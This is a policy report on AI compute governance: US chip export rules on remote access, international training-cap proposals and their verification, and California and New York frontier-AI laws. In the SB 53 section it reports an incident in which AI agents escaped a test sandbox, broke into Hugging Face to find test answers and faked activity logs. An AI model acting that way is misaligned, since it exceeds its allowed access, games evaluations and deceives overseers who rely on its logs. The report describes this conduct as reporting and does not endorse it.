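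Even before November, advanced chips needed a licence anywhere outside the US if the recipient or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo, according to a note on government guidance by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A Chinese company therefore needed a licence to buy 1,000 chips for a Malaysian subsidiary, but it could rent the same chips from a Malaysian data centre without one. This was because BIS had said in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to export controls, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

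Chinese companies began renting access to advanced chips early. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* reports that iFlyTek, a blacklisted speech-recognition company, rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties. By 2026 the best-known supplier of such access was Megaspeed, a Singapore company that served Chinese customers from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), US authorities also suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China.

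On 16 November 2026 BIS released an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), to stop companies in "countries of concern" from renting advanced chips. It took effect on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Its stated aim is to prevent these companies from using American chips to train advanced models. The uses BIS fears include weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, theft of algorithms and disinformation.

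The rule restricts remote access indirectly, by making BIS's controls on the movement of chips depend on who will rent the computing power. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the chip research firm of that name, describes this as treating remote access as an export. Anyone who exports advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips are destined for a data centre, in any country, that will provide a "significant" volume of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China (including Hong Kong), Macau, Russia, Iran or another embargoed country. "Knowledge" in export law includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't escape the requirement simply by not asking who will use the chips.

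The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. Export law has long counted a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country as a "transfer", even if nobody moves the item. A Malaysian company that starts renting its own chips to a Chinese developer may therefore need an American licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that this holds even if the company had no part in the original export. Companies that were already providing such services have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will decide applications case by case.

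"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of how fast a chip can work:

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Nvidia's H100 has a peak of about 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, or about 330 of the newer B200s. Sites networked to work as a unit count together. An operator that rents 500 H100s at one site to a Chinese company stays below the threshold, but it needs a licence if it adds another 500 at a linked site. A developer might try to rent 500 chips from each of several unrelated operators, but chips in a large training run must exchange data constantly, and the connections between the sites could make them "linked".

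This threshold is far lower than Biden's. At 16 bits, 12 million TPP is 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second, less than a hundredth of the 2023 order's reporting threshold for clusters. At 50% utilisation, such a cluster would take more than eight years to reach 10^26 operations. It could still train a useful model. DeepSeek's reported 2.7 million chip-hours for V3 would take 760 chips about five months.

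The 2023 order counted the operations in a training run, whereas the new rule uses TPP, which measures the speed of the hardware, whatever the customer does with it. A Chinese company that rents 2,000 H100s only to answer users' questions is covered, and so is one training a harmless weather model. The exception is for commercial recommender systems, such as software that picks products for online shoppers, and even these are subject to reporting duties, as EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) notes. A French or Indian company can rent 100,000 chips in the same data centre without triggering this part of the rule. It is better understood as a restriction on access to training hardware, based on the customer's nationality, than as a rule about how anyone trains.

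Another part of the rule requires a licence for any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporters file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American developer can therefore still train models in Malaysia. The rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which was never enforced, along with its export control on some model weights.

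### Where control of chips stops

BIS could in principle use chip licences to enforce rules on the training process abroad. It reviews applications case by case, so it could grant a licence on the condition that the customer reports its training runs or tests for dangerous capabilities. A developer in Malaysia would then have a duty like the one in Biden's order, and the operator would lose its supply of chips if it let the developer ignore that duty. The November rule does not impose such a duty as a standard condition. It is meant to deny computing power to certain companies, so it produces little information about the models those companies still manage to train.

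The new requirement applies to exports and transfers abroad, so a Chinese company renting a chip in a Virginia data centre appears to fall outside it. The 2024 cloud draft would at least have required a report. A bill the House of Representatives passed on 12 January 2026 would go further and let Commerce directly regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled items, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), but the Senate has not passed it.

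Chinese-made chips are the more serious limit. BIS can stop a Taiwanese factory from making advanced chips for a Chinese designer, and the November rule makes it harder for such a factory to show that a customer's chip isn't meant for AI. BIS has much less influence over a factory in China that already has its equipment. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes how Huawei surprised American officials in September 2023 with a phone chip made in China using a process well beyond what the controls were meant to allow. It also argues that officials underestimated how much a developer could do, even inefficiently, with large numbers of weaker chips. iFlyTek took this route after losing access to Nvidia's chips, and announced in January 2024 that it had trained a new model entirely on a Chinese platform built with Huawei. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's AI chips could itself violate American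 law, since Huawei had probably made them with restricted technology. The warning may deter data centres in countries such as Malaysia, but it will do little to deter those in China.

Once chips have been delivered, the threat of future restrictions is strong for an operator in Malaysia that wants next year's Nvidia chips, weak for an operator that has all the chips it needs, and useless for chips inside China. AIAIAI.FYI reports that, according to SemiAnalysis's data, more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, that would be around a million chips, over a thousand times the rule's threshold.

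Some chips also go to China legally. Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, provided the exporter meets certain conditions (Federal Register, 2026). It kept a presumption of denial for Chinese companies outside China. A Chinese developer may therefore be more likely to get a licence to buy H200s for use in Beijing than in Kuala Lumpur.

The chip rule can delay the training of a new model or make it more expensive, but it can do little to affect the use of a model whose weights are already published. At 8 bits per parameter, GLM-5's file is 744 gigabytes and fits in the memory of a single server with eight H200s. Those eight chips come to about 1% of the rule's threshold. A service with millions of users would need many more, but a small group running or fine-tuning the model would stay far below the threshold.

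### Arguments over the chip rule

Supporters mostly argue that export policy should be consistent. If the United States won't let a Chinese company buy a chip, it makes little sense to let the company rent the same chip outside China for the same purpose. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, who chairs the committee, called the rule an important step towards closing loopholes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies trying to get around the controls on shipments. The argument is sound up to a point, but the United States also licenses H200s for China itself, which makes it harder to say what the consistent policy is.

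China's commerce ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures, EconoTimes reports. Businesses object to the cost and the legal uncertainty. Morales (2026) reports in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* that Nvidia told customers they could be sued for serving Chinese clients. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. Writing about earlier bills on remote access in *AI Export Controls*, American Action Forum accepts that such restrictions would probably hold back foreign adversaries but expects them to limit innovation in the United States too.

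The law firm Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about past rentals "contestable", because BIS is now making claims about the legal status of deployments that companies set up while its published opinions said cloud services were not exports. The way the government made the rule may not help it either. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and that Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual public comment beforehand.

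The objection most relevant to training abroad is that the rule may move it to places where the United States can see even less of it. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to move training back to China and keep running models overseas. A Malaysian operator has usage records that American investigators can ask for, and it can cut off a customer who breaks the terms. The United States has no access to such records for a data centre in Inner Mongolia and no way to have a customer there cut off. Whether the rule is worth this loss of oversight depends on how much computing power Chinese developers can find at home. If they are badly short of chips, losing the rented ones will set them back, and that may matter more to Washington than the records. But if smuggled, licensed and Chinese-made chips can fill most of the gap, the United States will have lost information about their training without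 slowing it down much.

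## Proposals to license or cap training worldwide

If every country applied the same limit to training, a developer could not avoid it by moving abroad. Several groups have drafted international agreements on that principle, but all remain proposals. They are process rules in the strictest sense, because they would use the amount of training to determine whether a developer may make the model at all.

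### Where the limits would fall

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing or verifying agreements to license or cap training worldwide. Four set numerical limits: *Building the Pause Button* (Al Ramiah and colleagues), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues), *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre), and a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley.

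| | MIRI draft | *Building the Pause Button* | *A Narrow Path* | *Keep the Future Human* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bans training above (FLOP) | 10^24 | 10^25 | 10^27 | 10^27 |
| Licenses or monitors training above (FLOP) | 10^22 (monitoring) | none given | 10^25 (licence) | 10^25 (licence) |
| Bans clusters faster than (FLOP per second) | none given | none given | 10^19 | 10^20 |
| Licenses or monitors clusters faster than (FLOP per second) | 1.6 × 10^16 (16 H100 chips) | none given | 10^17 | 10^18 |

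The loosest ban starts at 1,000 times as much compute as the strictest. Training DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, would have been illegal under the MIRI draft but allowed without a licence under the other three proposals. Training Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would have been illegal under the MIRI draft and *Building the Pause Button* and would have needed a licence under the other two.

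Limits on a cluster's computing speed can also restrict how much training a developer can do. A cluster running at the maximum speed allowed in *A Narrow Path* would take more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so a developer who wanted to finish within a year could use only about a third of the nominal allowance. At the maximum speed allowed in *Keep the Future Human*, the same run would take about four months.

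### The MIRI draft, step by step

The MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is the most detailed of the four. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want to stop anyone from building AI that is much smarter than humans at every cognitive task, because they believe it would probably lead to human extinction. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and the halt could last for decades.

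Member states would first declare and locate their AI chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move into a monitored facility. Governments would use sales records, electricity data, whistleblowers, inspections and their intelligence services to look for undeclared chips. They would also track every new chip from the factory onwards.

Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing. Running existing models would remain legal. A training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and could use only methods from an approved list. Larger runs would be illegal. Further training of models that predate the agreement would have a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP, because a developer who starts from a strong model needs much less compute to make a stronger one.

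The limit on unmonitored clusters supports the main ban well, because sixteen H100s at 50% utilisation would need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But they would reach the 10^23 limit for existing models in about five months, so that limit would depend much more on people obeying it.

The draft also bans research that would make general AI systems more capable or undermine the inspections. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but argue that a limit on compute alone would still let developers make progress through better algorithms. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for governments to interview.

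Members of the agreement would not supply AI chips or chip-making equipment to states outside it. If an outside state tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and eventually act to disrupt the project.

The draft doesn't try to recall weights that are already public, so people could keep running them. A server with eight H200s, which is enough for GLM-5, falls below the draft's limits on both speed and memory, so nobody would monitor it. Scher and colleagues accept this because they consider current models safe enough to use. They wrote that in November 2025, and open-weight models have since become much better at hacking. If somebody publishes a dangerous model before an agreement takes effect, a limit on training won't affect the existing copies.

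### Whether rivals could check on each other

Neither China nor the United States would take the other's declaration on trust. Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into watching the chips in monitored facilities, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They expect tracking new chips to be feasible because so few companies handle the key steps in the supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines.

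Hidden chips are the main weakness of proposals to cap training worldwide. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million AI chips and could trace 15.7 million of them to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, but would still leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Satellite images reliably reveal data centres with about 10,000 H100s or more, according to the one study they rely on, but smaller sites are much harder to find. They could not rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a state actively hid it.

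How much this matters depends on the cap. At 50% utilisation, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would pass MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in less than three days, but it would need more than six years to reach 10^27. A low cap gives more protection against dangerous models but is far harder to verify. The survey does not settle whether protection or ease of verification should take priority, and the four proposals evidently differ on this.

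Declared chips are also hard to monitor. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but only where the operator cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to evade detection. Meters built into the chips would provide better evidence, but they would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site or, as a last resort, confirm that the chips were switched off.

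Such intrusive inspection has a precedent in the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other monitor nuclear sites despite deep mutual distrust. But AI models, unlike warheads, can earn money for private companies, and a state may be reluctant to admit inspectors to a military data centre that also does unrelated secret work.

### How a cap loses force

Better algorithms make a fixed cap less effective over time, as they do a reporting threshold. This is the central argument of Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*. Barnett, who also co-wrote the MIRI draft, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a dangerous capability needs C operations today, the cap is L and the yearly factor is r, the number of years until a developer can reach that capability legally is:

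t = log(C / L) / log(r)

If a capability needs 10^25 FLOP and the cap is 10^24, developers could reach it within the cap in just over two years if the compute required falls 3-fold each year, or in about seven months if it falls 60-fold. The 3-fold estimate may already be out of date. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast because the company was using AI to help develop them.

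Governments could respond by lowering the cap, but they would then have to monitor smaller clusters. If the limit of 16 H100s had to fall by two-thirds every year, it would be about five chips after one year and less than one after three. Eventually governments would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues think may be impossible and would be wrong in any case. This is their main reason for wanting to restrict research. Barnett points out that such restrictions will be much less effective once AI systems can do the research themselves, and that researchers might move to countries that refuse to cooperate. Spreading training over many small sites would weaken monitoring further.

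Once a developer has trained a dangerous model, a cap on training is no longer enough. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on only a few. The developer could offer to delete the weights, but nobody knows how to prove to another state that no copy survives, because ordinary training leaves copies on many machines. If the developer has published the weights, Barnett thinks it could be effectively impossible to stop people from running them.

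Barnett's paper recommends measures that would make a halt possible later, not an immediate halt: locating existing chips, keeping chip production concentrated, requiring developers to report capabilities, and talking to China. It also favours renting out computing power over selling chips to many small buyers, since large data centres are easier to track. By contrast, the American chip rule of November 2026 limits what computing power Chinese companies can rent.

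The argument that fixed caps become less effective over time is convincing, but whether it is a reason to hurry is less clear. Barnett argues that governments should act early because nobody will recognise the point of no return until it has passed. But treaties are slow. The first START treaty took nine years of intermittent negotiation, and in that time, even at the lowest of Barnett's estimates, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of almost 20,000. A cap written at the start of such talks would be useless by the end, so negotiators would also have to agree on how to revise it.

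### Amodei's plan and the employees' letter

The leaders of the largest AI companies have proposed something milder. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei, 2026). He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that powerful AI has large benefits and that companies can build it safely. The essay outlines an American law instead of a treaty.

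The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, summarises its five parts:

- Companies would assess a model's risks when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as at release.
- The government or licensed outsiders would test models, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, on the model of bank supervisors.
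- Companies would wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
- Companies could not train or deploy models beyond certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match.

The waiting period targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. It addresses one cause of the erosion that Barnett describes without counting operations. An earlier Anthropic framework would already have reviewed its compute thresholds at least once a year and eventually replaced them with capability thresholds, The Decoder reports. A confidential Anthropic draft that leaked in October set the harm threshold for the government to block a model at more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants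 AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*.

Earlier, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* of 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. A request for tools is closer to Barnett's position than to MIRI's ban. It also covers a gap in Amodei's law, which would not by itself bind a developer in China. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, addresses that gap separately by calling for cooperation with China on safety alongside continued export controls.

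A power to block releases would let the government stop an American company from publishing dangerous weights, but it would do nothing about weights the company had already published or weights published by a foreign company.

### Regulatory capture

AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that White House adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it regulates. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) also suggests that the companies may want rules that protect their position and keep out new competitors.

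Amodei acknowledged in September that Anthropic's support for regulation attracts this accusation, but parts of the plan count against it. The plan would exempt small companies. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should remain free to pass stricter laws and that obeying the federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company seeking protection would normally want the opposite on both points. Anthropic has also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks.

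The accusation of regulatory capture still has some merit. A challenger would come under the law just as it caught up with the leaders, and the leaders could spread the cost of evaluators and audits over much larger revenues. Anthropic's waiting period is also only 14 days, far shorter than Amodei wants the law to require. Häggström (2026) objects instead, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, that the promised slowdown is hopelessly small. The accusation applies poorly to the MIRI draft, since a ban at 10^24 FLOP would stop the leading companies from training new frontier models.

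### States that stay outside

A country that refused to join could attract the developers and researchers whom the members restrict. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, they estimate that the next competitor would probably need a couple of years.

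Supporters reply that countries outside the agreement would lack the chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a milder version, in which an international agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI and only certified countries could import advanced chips. This would give countries a reason to join. The incentive is strongest for countries that have few chips and cannot make their own, and it weakens as training becomes cheaper.

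The nuclear precedent is only partly encouraging. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and acquired weapons, as did North Korea, a former member. Scher and colleagues say that even one such failure would be unacceptable with superintelligence, so their draft provides for disrupting another country's project. That threat could deter a country outside the agreement, or it could start a conflict that would end cooperation between the members.

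Amodei's plan faces a smaller version of the problem. Parekh reports that Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A wait of 60 to 90 days would set them back by less than that, because they could keep working with older models, but the setback would recur with each new generation. Amodei replies, in Mowshowitz's summary, that the United States has other ways to slow China down and a long enough lead to take reasonable precautions. That is plausible for a few generations of models, if export controls hold and the lead is as long as Amodei thinks.

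## California and New York: duties placed on the company that trains

Amodei's plan would need an act of Congress. California and New York have already passed laws regulating the companies that train the largest models, and Illinois has since joined them, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California and New York use training compute to determine which companies are covered, but most of the duties concern how a company manages risk across all its largest models. California adopted this approach after its governor vetoed a bill that would have regulated training much more directly.

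### SB 1047, the bill that failed

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Critics expected ordinary models to cross that threshold soon as computing got cheaper, so a later amendment also required the training compute to have cost at least $100 million (Ball and Ramakrishnan, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, 2025). At the chip prices Heim and Koessler assumed that year, the amended bill would have applied from roughly 1.4 × 10^26 operations.

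Before training, the developer would have had to secure the model against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage, and take reasonable care to prevent one. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year. A first violation that caused harm could have cost the company up to 10% of the price of the training compute, and later ones up to 30%.

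An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the state Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups among the opponents. Developers of open-weight models, including Meta, objected because early drafts could be read as requiring a developer to shut down copies on other people's machines, which is impossible once the weights are published. They also objected because the drafts held the original developer responsible for derivative models, however heavily someone else had altered them.

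Wiener's amendments fully addressed the first objection by limiting the shutdown duty to training and to copies the developer controlled, but they only partly addressed the second. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer responsible for the result. That threshold is about nine times the estimated compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, so almost no one modifying a model would have reached it. Meta would still have had to take reasonable care that strangers could not cheaply turn a future Llama into something dangerous. Since anyone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards, the safest way to comply with a dangerous model would have been to keep its weights private.

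Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that by covering only the largest models, it "could give the public a false sense of security" (quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). Newsom argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill did not account for whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting. Exactly a year later he signed a law with the same threshold of 10^26 operations but much lighter duties.

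### SB 53: who is covered

Senate Bill 53, also by Wiener, followed *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom had commissioned after the veto. The report recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and the state checks their claims. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) noted that it left out the safety procedures before training, the shutdown requirement, the mandatory audits and the fines based on compute.

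The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. A company that uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning has trained a frontier model, even though neither stage crosses the threshold alone.

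The answer changes if two companies split the training. A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, that much computing power. Suppose one company publishes weights after the first 8 × 10^25 operations and another adds the remaining 3 × 10^25. The finished model is the same as before, but on the most natural reading neither company is a frontier developer, because neither has used 10^26 operations.

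SB 53 divides frontier developers by revenue, classing a developer as "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must publish a short report when they release a model, including details such as its intended uses and supported languages. They must also report serious incidents and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. However, only large developers face the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A heavily funded laboratory with no revenue could therefore face no fine under that provision, however capable its model.

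### What large developers must do

A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it tests for catastrophic risk, what it does about the results and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The developer chooses its own danger thresholds and safeguards, and the state can fine it for breaking the framework.

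This gives companies a reason to promise little. SB 53 also lets a company weaken its framework, provided it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development at certain danger points.

The law also covers models that a company uses only in-house. The framework must address the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, the company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessments of those risks. California may therefore learn about a dangerous model before its release, or even if the company never releases it, but no provision lets the state stop the training.

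Every frontier developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law recognises four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to the weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
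- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed an incident that did not fit neatly into any of these. It had been testing how well its models could hack, with their safety filters off, in an environment meant to have no route to the open internet. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected them to outside software libraries, moved through OpenAI's network and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 700 AI agents took part in the attack, and some faked parts of their activity logs.

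A state official told legislators in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had died and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the incident did not fit the first three categories. KQED attributes the result partly to the exclusion for safety tests, but that exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI was testing hacking. The faked logs might have qualified under the fourth category if they showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. That is plausible, because its definition did not require an injury and included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this increased the risk of critical harm.

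At the same hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, has since called for SB 53 to be strengthened. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reports that Bonta and a state senator have introduced a bill to slow AI development.

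According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), the choices California still faces on SB 53 include which companies the law should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. It must consider whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered. That would be difficult with a compute threshold if the developer kept its records abroad.

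### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it imposed broad duties without enough detail, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it, and signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

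New York's original act covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and models distilled from them at a cost of more than $5 million. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, drops the cost test and the distillation clause and copies California's definitions almost word for word. A developer could now distil a frontier model into a small one with nearly the same abilities, and the act would not cover the small one unless its own training passed 10^26 operations.

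New York is stricter in other ways. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having reason to believe one has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers, will run the system and can add reporting requirements. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York until it has filed a statement of its owners and contacts with that office. The penalty for operating without the statement is $1,000 a day. Large developers must also pay a share of the office's costs. The filing requirement is closer to registration than to a licence, since the act gives the office no power to refuse a company because its model is dangerous.

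| | SB 1047 (final text, vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act (as amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | over 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | over 10^26 operations | over 10^26 operations |
| Model-specific duties before training | security, safety protocol, shutdown capability | none | none |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Highest fine for a first violation | 10% of training compute cost | $1 million | $1 million |
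| Stated link to the state | none | none | model developed, deployed or operating there, even in part |
| When someone who modifies published weights is covered | at 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million | probably only after using over 10^26 operations themselves | probably only after using over 10^26 operations themselves |

### Training elsewhere, publishing everywhere

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's act requires training to happen in the state. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, and neither could avoid SB 53 by training its next model in Norway. For New York's act, the link to the state can be development, deployment or operation there, so it covers a company that trains in Texas and sells to New Yorkers, but not one that trains and uses its model only in Texas.

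SB 53 specifies no territorial link to California. The state's courts generally presume that a state law does not govern conduct entirely outside the state, so the attorney general would probably have to show some connection, such as an office or customers. The omission could also prompt a challenge under the "dormant" Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that bars states from discriminating against or unduly burdening trade with other states. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) suggests that New York's explicit territorial clause may help it defend against such a challenge.

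The Supreme Court's decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) helps both states. The court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens, although farmers raised almost all of the animals in other states. A state can therefore sometimes restrict sales within its borders based on production methods elsewhere. But the pork law applied to the sale, while SB 53 applies to the developer, so the decision supports New York's wording more than California's.

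Both laws define deployment to include making a model available for copying or modification, so publishing the weights counts as deployment. The developer must have its transparency report ready by then. Far fewer duties apply after release. The duty to describe how the developer protects weights covers only unreleased weights. If somebody uses a downloaded copy to cause a catastrophe, the developer may have to report it, but it has no usage logs to help it discover the misuse. A person who downloads and runs the model has no duty under SB 53.

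### Federal pre-emption

Congress could override both laws but had not done so by autumn 2026. A proposed moratorium on state AI laws failed in 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself, so the agencies need a conflicting federal law or a constitutional argument, such as one based on the Commerce Clause.

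In September 2026, Mission Local reported that the country still had no comprehensive federal AI law. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that companies had begun to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework laid out by Trump. Voluntary commitments do not displace state law, but California and New York both leave room for federal rules on one point, incident reporting. Their regulators may accept reporting under a federal law or guidance document in place of the state's own requirements, if the federal requirements are at least as strict.

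### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would go further than either state and stop using the model to decide which companies the law covers. Ball later worked at the White House science office and is now at OpenAI, which such a law would regulate. Their proposal would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is an illustration, and a legislature could instead count only spending on compute, or combine spending with a threshold for the model, such as 10^26 training operations.

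They make the familiar argument that compute is a weak measure of capability, but they also expect it to become harder to define which compute counts. If a run fails and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, someone has to decide whether to count the lost work. A model that keeps learning while people use it blurs the line between training and use. If a covered model produces a more efficient design, a legislature has to decide whether models built with that design are covered too. States might answer these questions differently, and developers would have an incentive to stay just below whatever threshold results.

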